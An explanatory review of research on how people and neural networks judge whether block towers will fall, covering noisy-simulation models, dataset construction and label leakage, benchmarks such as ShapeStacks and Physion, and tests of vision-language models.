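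With a single block, position errors can make an unstable block stay up as easily as they can make a stable one fall. A block with 0.6 of its length past the edge really falls, but it stays up in 31% of runs. A tower, however, falls if any one level tips. If a tower has three levels that could tip, each with 0.1 to spare, and the errors at each level are independent, all three hold in 0.69 × 0.69 × 0.69, or 33%, of runs. This stable tower therefore falls in the other 67%.

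If one of the three levels is 0.1 past its tipping point, the tower really falls. It stays up in a simulated run only if an error makes the unstable level appear stable and the other two levels hold, which happens in 0.31 × 0.69 × 0.69, or 15%, of runs. The simulation is therefore correct in 85% of runs for the unstable tower but only 33% for the stable one. This would explain why people expect too many towers to fall, and why a test with one box on a platform might never reveal that bias.

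The model also explains why someone might rate the same tower differently on different occasions. For the block with 0.4 of its width past the edge, the average of five runs has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with less than 5 for the average of 100 runs. Battaglia and colleagues compared the variation in people's answers with the variation in the model's, and estimated that people use three to seven runs. Huang and Liu later estimated three using a similar method. Both estimates may be too low, because lapses in attention also make people's answers vary, as using fewer runs would.

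### How well does the model match people?

In the first experiment, 13 people rated how likely each of 60 ten-block towers was to fall. They rated every tower six times, and after each answer they saw what the tower would do. Their average ratings correlated with the model's at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. The model matched people's ratings best with position errors of 20% of a block's shorter side and pushes about as strong as a light tap. Without either, the correlation dropped to 0.64.

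One tower in the set stands, but almost any small change would bring it down. People rated it among the least stable, as the noisy model predicted. They did not improve with practice, and another ten people who never saw the outcomes gave almost the same ratings, so participants must have had the ability before the experiment.

The correlation of 0.92 is weaker evidence for the model because Battaglia and colleagues chose the amounts of noise that gave the best match. Their next experiment was a stricter test because they kept those amounts and asked a different question. Ten people judged which way each tower would fall, and their average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's for 89% of towers. Random guesses would be that close for only 25%.

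People also took weight into account. Battaglia and colleagues made pairs of towers with the same shape but different arrangements of heavy and light blocks, using colour to show which blocks were heavy. People's ratings of whether these towers would fall had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's ratings, but only 0.63 with those of a version that treated all blocks as equally heavy.

In the last experiment, people imagined someone bumping a table that held stacks of red and yellow blocks, and judged which colour was more likely to fall off. Some tables had obstacles along the edges. When people did not know where the bump would come from, their answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's and 0.68 with those of a version that ignored the obstacles.

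The range of questions people can answer is the best evidence for simulation. Someone who had only learned what unstable towers look like would have no obvious way to answer a question about obstacles on a table. Battaglia and colleagues tested a model that used visible features, such as the number, positions and heights of the blocks, and it matched people's judgments less well than the simulation model in every experiment. However, they chose these features themselves, and neural networks can use much subtler ones.

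### Can people tell from a tower's appearance?

Conwell, Doshi and Alvarez (2019), in *Human-Like Judgments of Stability Emerge from Purely Perceptual Features*, used a neural network that had learned to recognise objects in photographs but not to judge stability. They left its image features almost unchanged and trained only a simple classifier to judge from them whether a tower was stable. People judged 94% of two-block towers and 79.8% of six-block towers correctly, compared with 92.3% and 78.6% for the classifier. The classifier also agreed with people about individual towers as closely as people agreed with one another.

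The visible cues in a picture of a tower are therefore enough to match people's accuracy, but people may not use them. The classifier needed 25,000 labelled towers of each height, while Battaglia's participants had no training beyond a lifetime's experience of things falling.

Conwell and colleagues also showed people each tower for only a quarter of a second before covering it, and gave them 1.5 seconds to answer. People still got 66% to 77% right, depending on the tower's height. A glance therefore provides much of the necessary information, but people could have run a quick simulation from memory before they answered.

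In *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability*, Liu, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) tested which features people use to judge stability. They showed adults and children aged five and six a single tilted object and asked whether it would fall onto a table or to the ground. Both groups judged two objects alike if their geometric centres were in the same place, even though one was taller. When the objects were the same height but their centres were in different places, adults judged them differently and children did not. Liu and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on the geometric centre, which children may locate less precisely.

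This conclusion is compatible with simulation. In an object of uniform material, the geometric centre is the centre of mass, so an accurate simulation would depend on it too. Judging a single object also doesn't require people to allow for the load above each level, which is the hard part of judging a tower. People expected the objects to fall to the ground at smaller tilts than they really would, whereas the feature-based models made the opposite error.

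Aulet, Konuk and Cantlon (2024), in *Humans and deep neural networks can use perceptual features*, looked for effects of stability in a task where they thought simulation was very unlikely. Ten adults saw an upside-down tower for half a second, then picked out the same picture from a pair. The adults were slower when the towers in the pair were both stable or both unstable. But two stable towers may simply look more alike than a stable and an unstable one, and Huang and Liu found that people judge how blocks fall about as well when the scene is upside down.

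Aulet and colleagues also found that neural networks could judge a tower's stability better than chance after the researchers cut each picture into a 10 × 10 grid and scrambled it. Nobody could simulate a tower's fall from a scrambled picture, so the fragments must still contain some cues to stability. The networks had learned from 8,000 pictures of towers, but people may never have learned such cues.

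### A network that resembles people more than physics does

Calabro, Bainbridge and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and convolutional neural networks prioritize similar visual features*, asked 500 people whether five-block towers would fall. They also trained a convolutional neural network, a type designed for images, on other towers from the ShapeStacks collection, using a physics program to supply the correct answers. People's average judgments correlated more strongly with the network's predictions (0.718) than with the physics program's answers (0.406). The network's predictions also correlated more strongly with people's judgments than with the program's answers (0.509).

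Calabro and colleagues then tracked the eyes of 40 people as they judged 100 towers. They also covered one small patch of each picture at a time and measured how much the network's prediction changed. People tended to look at the patches that changed the prediction most, with a correlation of about 0.52. People who gave the same answer also looked at more similar places than people who disagreed. But someone who simulates a fall also needs to look at blocks that stick out, so the overlap does not show that people judge towers as the network does.

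The physics program's low correlation is not evidence against the simulation account either, because that program had no noise and could only label each tower "stand" or "fall". If three blocks had 0.1, 0.4 and 0.6 of their width past a table's edge, a noise-free program would label them "stand", "stand" and "fall". With position errors of 0.2 block widths, they would fall in 2%, 31% and 69% of simulations. People would presumably think the second block more likely to fall than the first, and only the noisy simulation reflects this.

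Calabro and colleagues acknowledge that they used the program only to get the right answers for comparison. They suggest that future work compare networks with the simulation account's own model.

Their network shows that a system can learn from correct answers and still make many of the mistakes people make. This may be because both rely on a flat picture, which does not show exactly where each block is.

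### Noisy simulation against neural networks

Zhang and colleagues compared neural networks with a noisy simulation in 2016. To make the comparison fairer, the simulation started from pictures, as the networks did. It estimated the blocks' positions from three views of a pile, then ran 20 times with random shifts and pushes. The networks were LeNet, a small network designed to read handwritten digits, and the larger AlexNet. Each learned from 200,000 pictures of four-block piles. The table shows how often people and models were right. The AlexNet results are for the version that had first learned to recognise objects in photographs.

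| Judge | Four blocks, stable | Four blocks, unstable | Three blocks | Five blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38.0% | 92.9% | 76.5% | 59.0% |
| Noisy simulation | 40.7% | 99.0% | 72.0% | 56.0% |
| LeNet | 91.3% | 89.0% | 50.5% | 64.0% |
| AlexNet | 94.5% | 94.7% | 51.0% | 78.5% |

People expected about 77% of the four-block piles to fall, although only half were unstable. The simulation had almost the same bias, and the networks had almost none. Networks trained on only 1,000 pictures were about as accurate as people overall but still lacked the bias. For stable piles that looked very precarious, LeNet was right 93% of the time, while people and the simulation consistently predicted a fall.

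Zhang and colleagues chose the simulation's noise levels to match people's performance on four-block piles, so the similar overall accuracy is not surprising. The results for other heights are better evidence, because people and the simulation both did best with three blocks and worst with five, as expected if errors build up with each level. The networks did no better than chance with three blocks, the easiest piles for people.

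However, people do not always expect so many towers to fall. In a test with equal numbers of stable and unstable towers, someone who recognises only 38% of the stable ones can score at most 69% overall. Conwell's participants scored at least 79.8% on similar towers, so their bias must have been weaker. The camera angle might explain the difference, but researchers would need to establish the cause before using the bias to choose between accounts.

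The networks' failure with three blocks is also weak evidence about networks in general. Aulet and colleagues found that newer networks stayed above chance when the number of blocks changed. Zhang and colleagues had themselves suggested that training on more varied scenes might help.

### Do people imagine gravity pulling at an angle?

Huang and Liu propose that people's uncertainty comes from their sense of gravity as well as from imprecise vision or imagined pushes. They showed ten adults stacks of ten blocks collapsing under simulated gravity that pulled at up to 45 degrees from vertical, and asked whether each collapse looked normal. People accepted 91% of collapses under vertical gravity and about half when gravity was 20 degrees off. Huang and Liu conclude that people represent gravity's direction as a bell curve centred on straight down, with a standard deviation of about 20 degrees.

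Another group rated the stability of 60 stacks. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with a simulation that used vertical gravity and at 0.75 with one that drew a new direction of gravity from the bell curve for each run. The correlations were close, but the stacks came out much more stable in the simulation with vertical gravity than in people's ratings, while the other simulation had no significant bias.

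Uncertainty about the direction of gravity would also explain why tall objects look less stable. A column on flat ground would tip if gravity tilted far enough to point from its centre of mass past the edge of its base. That takes a tilt of 45 degrees for a cube but only about 18 degrees for a column three times as tall as it is wide.

In the same calculation, a single block standing on end would topple in roughly 30% of simulations, even on a flat floor, because the blocks were three times as long as they were wide. A reviewer objected that people do not expect a block to fall if nothing disturbs it. Huang and Liu replied that people do feel a standing needle might fall, and that a model with imagined pushes makes the same prediction. They accept that the two explanations are mathematically equivalent, so stability ratings alone cannot be used to tell them apart.

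Huang and Liu offer other evidence that imagined pushes do not explain people's answers. The answers did not change when a wall shielded one side of the stack from wind, or when the whole scene was upside down. But the reviewer also pointed out that people may misjudge the depth or height of blocks on a screen. If so, a collapse under tilted gravity might look normal even to someone who knows which way is down. Adding a wall would not rule out this explanation, and turning the scene upside down might not either.

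### What simulation has trouble explaining

A tower of ten blocks can move in 60 independent ways, because each block can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. A physics program has to track all 60 at once, since a force at one end of the tower can affect the other end. Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, point out that people don't seem to reason this way about other mechanisms. In 1992 Mary Hegarty tracked people's eyes as they worked out how a set of pulleys would move, and found that they worked through the pulleys one connection at a time.

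Davis and Marcus also argue that matching people's answers is weak evidence of how people reach them, because different methods can give the same answers. Earlier researchers also measured response times. When people imagined two gears turning until marks on them met, they took longer for larger turns, as they should if they were picturing the movement. Measuring response times for towers would be a stronger test than another correlation between a model's answers and people's. If people simulate a collapse, they might take longer to judge towers that start to fall slowly.

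In *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (2021), Davis, Marcus and colleagues add that people's accuracy can depend on how they have to answer. People are poor at drawing the path of a pendulum's weight after someone cuts the string, but much better at placing a bucket to catch it. If people used the same simulation for both tasks, their answers should be about equally accurate. Davis and colleagues accept that people sometimes simulate, but think simulation is a small part of physical reasoning.

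*Limits on simulation approaches in intuitive physics* (Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues, 2021) reports three kinds of error that a simulation should not make. People lost track of which object was where, put events in the wrong order and judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. The last error is the most damaging to the idea that people judge by simulation. If a ball hits a wall in six out of ten simulations, it cannot hit the wall and then a block in more than six. Someone who counted outcomes would therefore never rate the combination as more likely, however noisy the simulations were.

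Defenders of the simulation account can reply that people simulate only some of the objects in a scene, and a model that does this reproduces the error well. This reply is plausible, but it is inconsistent with the idea that people run a full physics program in their heads.

Battaglia and colleagues had already acknowledged that people may use simpler rules when a simulation would require too much time or precision. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) combines simulation and simpler rules in one model. A combined account fits the evidence better than pure simulation, but it needs to predict when people will switch between the two. Otherwise it could fit almost any result, because researchers could attribute correct answers to simulation and mistakes to the simpler rules.

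### What people see and remember

When adults rebuild an unstable tower from memory, they tend to make it more stable than it was. Uddenberg and colleagues had expected the opposite, since people notice instability easily and often exaggerate striking features in memory. In their experiment with six-block towers, people saw 56 unstable towers and rebuilt 36 as more stable, 9 as less stable and 11 as equally unstable. With four-block towers, which are easier to remember, they rebuilt 18 as more stable and only one as less stable.

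This is compatible with people's tendency to expect towers to fall, because a person can remember a tower as slightly straighter than it was and still think it will fall. Uddenberg and colleagues suggest that people may remember how well each block sat on the one beneath. All the towers were locally stable, so someone who remembered each pair of neighbouring blocks as well balanced would tend to build a tower that was more stable overall. People may also expect stable arrangements because unstable ones do not last long in everyday life.

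If people do expect stability, they might also see stable towers sooner. Sankar, Beck and Uddenberg tested this in *Does physical stability facilitate visual detection?* (2026) by showing people towers and scrambled blocks very briefly. In their preliminary results, people did not need less time to detect stable towers than unstable ones. An expectation of stability may therefore affect memory without affecting what people first see.

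Gravity can also influence how people perceive timing. In *Seeing from the ground up*, Wong, Shah and Scholl (2025) showed people a stack of two blocks that appeared either together or one after the other. When the top block came first, people often thought both had appeared at once. They rarely made this mistake when the bottom block came first, and the difference disappeared when the blocks seemed to lie flat on the table. People apparently expect a stack to be built from the bottom up, even when they only have to report the timing.

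### What brain scans add

In 2016 Jason Fischer and colleagues used functional MRI, which measures changes in blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to look for brain areas involved in predicting physical events. People watched films of block towers and judged either how each tower would fall or what colours its blocks were. Both tasks used the same films, so differences in activity could not come from the pictures. Some areas in the frontal and parietal lobes, at the front and upper back of the brain, were more active when people predicted the fall than when they judged the colours.

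Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, tested whether those areas simulate what happens next or only keep track of where the blocks are. They reasoned that if the areas run simulations, they should be more active for unstable scenes, where there is more movement to work out, and the scans showed that they were. In these areas, the pattern of activity that distinguished stable from unstable scenes also carried over from one type of scene to another. The brain areas best known for recognising objects showed no such general pattern.

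Pramod and colleagues ran a similar test on convolutional networks trained to recognise objects. The networks' features could separate stable from unstable scenes within one type, such as block towers, but not across different types. This limits what Conwell's result can explain, because people can judge both a tower and a vase near the edge of a shelf, but features that reveal an unstable tower may be useless for the vase.

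The scans fit the simulation account but do not prove it. An unstable scene may hold people's attention more, which could increase activity in these areas without any simulation. The areas could also detect that a scene is unstable without simulating how it will fall. A symposium at the Vision Sciences Society, *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines*, raised the question of whether people need these areas to reason about physics. Researchers could test this by temporarily disrupting the areas with magnetic stimulation and checking whether people get worse at judging if towers will fall but not at comparing their colours.

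## How were towers turned into training and test data for neural networks?

A neural network that judges whether a tower is stable usually learns from thousands of pictures labelled "stable" or "unstable". Building and photographing that many towers by hand would take too long, so researchers generate them on a computer. A program chooses a position for each block, draws the tower, then switches on simulated gravity and records whether anything falls. The researchers train the network on most of the pictures and test it on the rest. A careless choice at any of these steps can include unintended clues to the answer, which let the network score well without judging stability.

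### Where the answer can leak

The first choice is how far to shift the blocks, which determines how many towers fall. *Human causal perception in a cube-stacking task* (2025) used two-cube stacks designed so that about half would collapse. Each cube's position in both horizontal directions was drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.35 cube widths, so the offset between the two centres in either direction has a standard deviation of 0.5 cube widths. The upper cube's centre is then over the lower cube about 68% of the time in each direction, and about 47% of the time in both.

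A dataset that mixes tower heights needs equal numbers of stable and unstable towers at each height, not just overall. Suppose that 80% of the two-block towers stand but only 20% of the four-block towers do. With equal numbers of each height, half of all the towers are stable, yet a network that only counts blocks can be right 80% of the time. Groth and colleagues prevented this in ShapeStacks by balancing stable and unstable stacks at every height.

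A picture can reveal whether a tower is stable if the program takes it after switching on gravity, when the blocks of an unstable tower may already have shifted. Background or lighting can also reveal the answer if it tends to differ between stable and unstable towers. Lerer and colleagues randomly varied the background, lighting and camera position to help their networks generalize to new pictures, which also keeps these features from revealing the label. Programmers often alter training pictures to get more use out of them, but they can't rotate a tower picture far, because a stable tower would then seem to lean and its label would be wrong. Groth and colleagues allowed only very small rotations.

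A label can be wrong if the simulation stops too soon, because a tower that topples very slowly may still be standing after two seconds. To avoid such errors, Groth and colleagues discarded stacks on which calculation and simulation disagreed. This probably removed some stacks close to the tipping point, which would make the test a little easier.

The last risk comes from dividing the pictures into training and test sets. ShapeStacks shows each stack from 16 camera angles. If some views of a stack were in the training set and others in the test set, a network could recognise the stack and recall its label. Groth and colleagues therefore kept all 16 views of a stack in the same set. Holding out every stack of a given height or block type is a harder test, because the network has seen no stacks of that kind in training.

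### Simulated towers and painted cubes

Lerer and colleagues reserved 12,288 of their 180,000 simulated towers for testing. They also filmed 493 real towers, of which 115 had two cubes, 139 had three and 239 had four. Some of the networks they trained output only the probability of a fall. Their own network, PhysNet, also predicted which block, if any, would occupy each part of the picture at the start and after one, two and four seconds.

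PhysNet judged 89.1% of the simulated towers and 66.7% of the real ones correctly. GoogLeNet, an existing network for recognising objects, scored 86.5% and 69.0%. The difference on real towers is within the margin of error. Ten people who judged the same kinds of pictures did about as well as PhysNet on real towers and worse on simulated ones.

GoogLeNet was trained on ordinary photographs before it was trained on towers. Without that earlier training, it still scored 86.5% on simulated towers but only 59.2% on real ones, a gap that testing on simulated towers alone would not have revealed.

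Some of the drop in accuracy on real towers may come from a mismatch in physics rather than from how the network processes images. Lerer and colleagues did not match the simulated blocks' physical properties to those of the wooden cubes, which had small manufacturing flaws. They suspect this is why PhysNet tended to predict that real towers were more stable than they were.

PhysNet's predictions of where the blocks would land are harder to assess. One measure divides the area where the predicted and actual positions overlap by the total area they cover. PhysNet scored 75.4%, but a prediction that nothing would move scored 72.0%. Lerer and colleagues acknowledge that this measure is flawed and prefer one that accounts for the network's confidence. PhysNet clearly beat the simple alternatives on that second measure.

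To test PhysNet on new tower heights, the researchers left either all the three-block towers or all the four-block towers out of its training data. The table shows PhysNet's accuracy in per cent.

| Heights in training | Simulated, 2 blocks | Simulated, 3 blocks | Simulated, 4 blocks | Real, 2 blocks | Real, 3 blocks | Real, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 94.5 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 73.2 |
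| 2 and 3 | 95.0 | 87.4 | 77.3 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 70.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 93.5 | 84.5 | 83.6 | 55.7 | 67.6 | 69.9 |

On simulated towers, PhysNet's accuracy fell by 7.4 percentage points when its training data left out four-block towers and by 3.4 points when the data left out three-block towers. The smaller drop makes sense, because three lies between the heights it trained on. On real towers, accuracy fell by 3.1 points without four-block towers in training and rose by 2.1 points without three-block towers, but both changes were within the margin of error.

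Lerer and colleagues conclude that the networks must have used local features of the towers and not memorised whole arrangements. This is a fair argument against memorisation, but a network that checked each block against the one below and ignored the load above would also perform fairly well on towers of a new height.

The photographs have stayed in use longer than the networks. Later studies that use the photographs include *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026).

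### Towers of up to 14 blocks

A few days after Lerer's paper appeared, Li, Azimi and colleagues (2016) published *To Fall Or Not To Fall*, which described a similar project with taller towers. They simulated 1,000 towers for each of the 16 combinations of height (4, 6, 10 or 14 blocks), block size (equal or varied) and depth (one layer or several). The blocks were all the same colour, which made their edges harder to see. The program took each picture before it switched on gravity, and counted a tower as unstable if any block moved more than a set distance within two seconds. The network, which had already learned to recognise objects in photographs, only had to classify each tower as stable or unstable.

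With equal blocks in a single layer, accuracy fell from 93.0% for 4 blocks to 71.2% for 14. With several layers, it fell from 99.2% to 57.0%, partly because blocks at the front hid those behind. The 99.2% figure is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues do not report how many towers in each group were stable. Four blocks spread over several layers often make a low pile, and if nearly all such piles stand, a network could score very well by always answering "stable".

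Each of these networks learned from one group. A single network trained on all 16 groups reached 82.4% accuracy on the single-layer towers of 14 equal blocks, up from 71.2%. Li and colleagues see this as a sign of strong generalisation, but that network also had 8,000 training pictures instead of 500.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a network could transfer between small and large towers. After training on towers of 4 and 6 blocks, it judged 69.9% of those with 10 and 14 correctly. When trained on the large towers and tested on the small ones, it scored 86.9%. They attribute this higher score to the richer features it learned from complex towers. A simpler explanation is that small towers are easier. The network trained on all sizes averaged about 94% on small towers and 76% on large ones, so each transfer score was 6 or 7 points below that network's average for the same group of towers.

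This study used no real photographs. The group then used the predictions to choose where to put a block. In *Visual Stability Prediction and Its Application to Manipulation*, by Li, Leonardis and Fritz (2016), the network predicted which placements on an existing structure would be stable, and a robot used one of them. *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019) extended this work by training a program to stack blocks by trial and error.

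### Two reasons for a stack to fall

Groth and colleagues built ShapeStacks around two causes of instability. An object can overhang the one below it too far, or it can rest on a curved surface, such as a ball, which gives it almost nothing to rest on wherever it is placed. About half of the stacks contain only cubes. The rest mix box-shaped blocks, cylinders and balls, and the unstable ones are split evenly between the two causes. Each unstable stack has exactly one such fault, and the data include its location.

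Without this separation, a network could score well on the mixed stacks by recognising shapes. Half of these stacks are stable, a quarter have an overhang and a quarter have a curved surface under a load. The rule "a stack falls only if something rests on a curved surface" is therefore right 75% of the time, although it ignores the centre of mass.

The best network that Groth and colleagues tested, Inception v4, did better than this rule on 46,560 pictures from both halves of the collection. The rule would score only about 62%, because it classifies every stack of cubes as stable. Inception scored 77.7% after training on cubes alone. After training on mixed shapes it scored 84.9%, so it must have detected many of the overhangs.

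Groth and colleagues were surprised that the network trained on cubes did so well on other shapes, and suggest that it had learned the principle of the centre of mass. But about 53% of the test pictures showed only cubes, so the result is weaker evidence about new shapes than it seems.

The ranking reversed on Lerer's photographs, which show only cubes. The network trained on cubes scored 74.7%, and the one trained on mixed shapes scored 66.3%. PhysNet had scored 66.7%, and the best earlier system had scored 75% by reconstructing the scene and running a physics program on it. Pretraining on ordinary photographs changed Inception's scores on the real towers by less than two points, whereas it had raised GoogLeNet's by almost ten. Groth and colleagues credit their varied stacks and altered training pictures for how well the network performed on real towers.

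The researchers then checked whether the network responded to the part of the stack that made it unstable, by blurring one small patch of a picture at a time and noting which patch changed the prediction most. In 79.9% of unstable stacks, that patch lay in the area around the faulty object and the first object to fall. The figure was 87.1% for curved surfaces and 76.5% for overhangs. The network was therefore sensitive to both kinds of fault, but the evidence is weaker than these figures alone would imply, because the area covers so much of the stack that a random point on the stack would fall within it 59% of the time.

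A better test was to use the network to help build something. Groth and colleagues held an unstable stack in place while a search program, relying only on the network's predictions, looked for a spot on top where another object would stop the stack from falling. The program usually found one. Centring the new object on the one below would not have worked, so the network's predictions must have reflected, to some extent, how a load on one side balances a load on the other.

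Researchers still use ShapeStacks. Calabro and colleagues trained Inception v4 on it from scratch and averaged about 75%. They note that this is slightly above Groth's 74.7%, but the two scores can't be compared because Groth's was for photographs of real cubes. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned ShapeStacks simulations into 300 questions in which a model sees the start of a film and has to choose the frames that come next. The wrong choices are shuffled or reversed frames, so a model might rule some of them out from the order of events alone.

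*Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) concludes that the main difficulty in ShapeStacks is getting the relevant information from the image. *VideoREPA* (2025) uses Physion, a video-based test, instead of ShapeStacks because objects in ShapeStacks move in comparatively few ways.

### From pictures to films

*CoPhy* (Baradel, Neverova and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test that depends on properties a single picture cannot show, such as how heavy or slippery a block is. A network receives a six-second film of three or four stacked cubes, which may fall. It then receives the starting arrangement with one cube moved or removed, and has to predict where every cube will end up. Some cubes are ten times as heavy as others, friction varies, and gravity may pull slightly sideways. The weights, friction and gravity stay the same in both parts, so the film contains clues about them.

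Baradel and colleagues made 146,000 of these tower experiments. To prevent shortcuts, they ensured that about half of the changed towers stood, and that changing the hidden settings could change the outcome of every set-up. A network therefore could not reliably predict the outcome from the changed tower alone.

The first film helped slightly. With three cubes, the network that saw it correctly predicted whether a cube would stay put 76.8% of the time, compared with 71.8% for a network that saw only the changed tower and 85.4% for one that received the true hidden settings. When networks trained on three cubes judged towers of four, the scores were 73.8%, 70.1% and 77.3%, in the same order.

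Baradel and colleagues' claim that their network predicts better than humans is true only in a narrow sense. They gave people ten seconds to click where each of three cubes would end up. People missed by 54.5 pixels on average and the network by 28.3, in pictures 448 pixels wide. But clicking on the cubes' starting positions every time would have given an average error of only 32.8 pixels. About half of the towers do not move, so predicting no movement scores well on this measure.

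*Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended CoPhy's method beyond prediction by adapting it for programs that learn by trial and error.

*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses videos of eight types of scene, including dominoes, rolling objects and, in the "support" scenes, stacks that may fall over. The viewer sees the first 1.5 seconds and predicts whether a red object will touch a yellow one. In the support scenes, contact often depends on whether the stack falls, but a network can correctly predict the fall and still be wrong about where the pieces land.

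Each type of scene has 2,000 films for general training, 1,000 labelled films for learning to answer the question and 150 for testing. The general training films do not mark which objects matter, so a network can learn how things move without learning to answer the question. Half of the test films end in contact.

On the support scenes, people were right 76.3% of the time, and the best network that used the films was right 69.1% of the time. Bear and colleagues also tested three networks that received the exact position and shape of every object. Across all the scenes, these did much better than the networks that used the films, and the researchers conclude that vision is the main obstacle. That conclusion does not hold for the stacks in the support scenes, where the three networks scored between 62.6% and 69.5%, about the same as or worse than the best network that used the films.

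Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, tested V-JEPA2, a newer network that learned from unlabelled video. They left it unchanged and trained a small additional network to predict contact from its features. It scored 80.3% on stacks, compared with the 75.5% they reported for people. On dominoes, however, it scored 58.2% and people scored 68.7%, and its mistakes often differed from people's.

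Physion is still used as a test. *Time-JEPA* (2026) uses it to check whether a network that has learned to predict contact in six types of scene can do so in a seventh. A successor, Physion++, adds hidden properties such as mass and friction. *PhysMind* (2026) approaches it by rebuilding the filmed scene as a program and running it forward, much as people do according to the simulation account.

### What does a high score show?

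Fuchs and colleagues produced the best evidence that a network can score well on towers for the wrong reason. They made 4,000 towers. Checking each block against the one below gives the right answer for the "easy" half but the wrong answer for the "hard" half, which contains staircases and counterweighted stacks like those described at the start.

Inception v4 scored 96% after training on both the easy and hard halves of the data, but its error rate was 6% on hard towers and 2% on easy ones. After training on easy towers alone, it judged only 66% of the hard ones correctly, a weakness that a test with only easy towers would not have revealed.

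After training on hard towers alone, the network scored 51% across the easy and hard halves together, no better than guessing. In hard towers, a block that looks badly placed is a sign that the tower will stand. A network that learned this reversed rule would get the hard towers right and the easy ones wrong, which would explain the score.

Fuchs and colleagues largely corrected both faults. They attached a small second network to predict, from the main network's features, whether each block would be safe on its own. They then trained the main network to make this prediction impossible, so that it could not rely on the misleading cue. After training on easy towers, its accuracy on hard ones rose from 66% to 88%. For the network trained on hard towers, they added the task of identifying the level at which the tower gives way, and accuracy across both halves rose from 51% to 90%. The same type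 of network could therefore learn something much closer to the real rule, but little in the original training required it to.

High accuracy on new towers shows that the pictures contain enough information to judge most towers of that kind, and that the network has not just memorised its training set. The network may still not have learned why towers fall. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) points out that PhysNet's towers were much simpler than those in studies of adults, and leaves open whether such networks ever learn to represent objects and forces in general. Success on towers with counterweights, or with heights absent from training, is better evidence that a network has learned why towers fall than a high average score, because fewer shortcuts would produce it.

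Networks also don't easily transfer skill between stacks and other events. Bear and colleagues found that networks trained on one type of Physion scene generally did poorly on most others. One of the networks with exact information did badly on stacks unless it had trained on them.

A network with a narrow skill can still be useful if its training data match the task. *StackGen3D* (2026) trains a network to predict stability from the blocks' positions and weights, then uses it to select stable structures for training a second network, which designs new ones. The researchers first trained the stability predictor on simple stacks. Before using it on more complex structures, they generated examples of those, labelled them with a physics program and trained it again.

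## Can vision-language models judge and build towers?

In published tests, vision-language models without special training have done little better than guessing when asked whether a tower will fall. These models learn from a huge mixture of pictures and text, rather than from thousands of labelled towers as Lerer's and Groth's networks did, and a researcher can simply ask them the question in words. Further training on towers helps a lot with similar pictures but much less with anything else. All these results come from models older or smaller than the best ones of late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a tower test of those newer models.

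### Photographs of wooden towers

*Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* compared five models with 107 people on 100 photographs of Lerer's wooden towers. Luca Schulze Buschoff, Elif Akata and colleagues chose three small open models and two large commercial ones, OpenAI's GPT-4V and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They first used easy questions to test how well the models could see the towers. The models nearly always named the background colour correctly. GPT-4V and Claude 3 also did well at listing the blocks' colours from top to bottom, but most of the small models did worse.

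People judged the towers' stability correctly 65.6% of the time. The researchers describe GPT-4V and Claude 3 as slightly above chance and the small models as no better than chance. Of the two larger models, however, only GPT-4V had a statistically significant result (p = 0.028, compared with 0.078 for Claude 3). Even if all five models were guessing, at least one would do that well about 13% of the time.

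GPT-4V's accuracy may also have been close to people's. Its odds of calling a tower stable were 2.6 times as high for stable towers as for unstable ones. If it favoured neither answer, it would have been right about 62% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way for 100 photographs. GPT-4V and people differed more clearly in which towers they thought would fall. The average person's answers explained about 35% of the variation in individual people's answers, while GPT-4V's explained about 7%.

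The same study tested the models on pictures of larger stacks, with 6 to 19 blocks, where they had to predict what would happen if someone removed a block, as in the game Jenga. Even the best model miscounted the blocks by more than one on average. Yet GPT-4V and Fuyu, one of the small models, came close to people at estimating how many blocks would fall. They also beat a baseline that always guessed half the number of blocks in the picture. If only a few blocks usually fall, though, a model could beat that baseline by always giving a small number.

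The researchers also asked how responsible one block was for keeping the others up, on a scale from 0 to 100. Fuyu and Claude 3 answered 100 for every picture, which is another reason to doubt that Fuyu understood the stacks. The other two small models always answered 50. Only GPT-4V varied its answers, and those answers had little in common with people's.

Models released over the following year had similar trouble with the ShapeStacks collection. *From Diagnosis to Improvement* (2025) showed models several views of stacks of two to six objects and asked whether each stack was balanced. No open model reached 60% accuracy, even though extra views should make it easier to see how far each object sticks out. Models with larger language components did slightly better, but the relationship was weak.

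### Does training on towers help?

In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) gave extra training on towers to two small models, versions of Qwen2-VL with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Each training run used 10,000 simulated pictures with the correct answers. The towers had two to seven blocks, and about half of the towers at each height were stable.

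Before this training, the models did about as well as guessing. After training on towers of two to four blocks, they correctly judged 68% to 83% of new towers of those heights. Their accuracy fell on towers of five to seven blocks but stayed above that of the original models. Models trained on the taller towers did no better on tall towers than models trained on short ones, perhaps because the taller towers were too hard to learn from.

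People averaged 63% on these pictures, and the trained models often did better. But people judged only 62% of the two-block towers correctly, compared with 94% for Conwell's participants. So these pictures were probably hard to read, and the models may have gained their advantage by learning how this simulator draws a tower.

The results on Lerer's photographs support that explanation. The larger model trained on simulated towers of two to four blocks was better than chance only on photographs of four-block towers. Some of the trained models did worse than chance on towers of certain heights.

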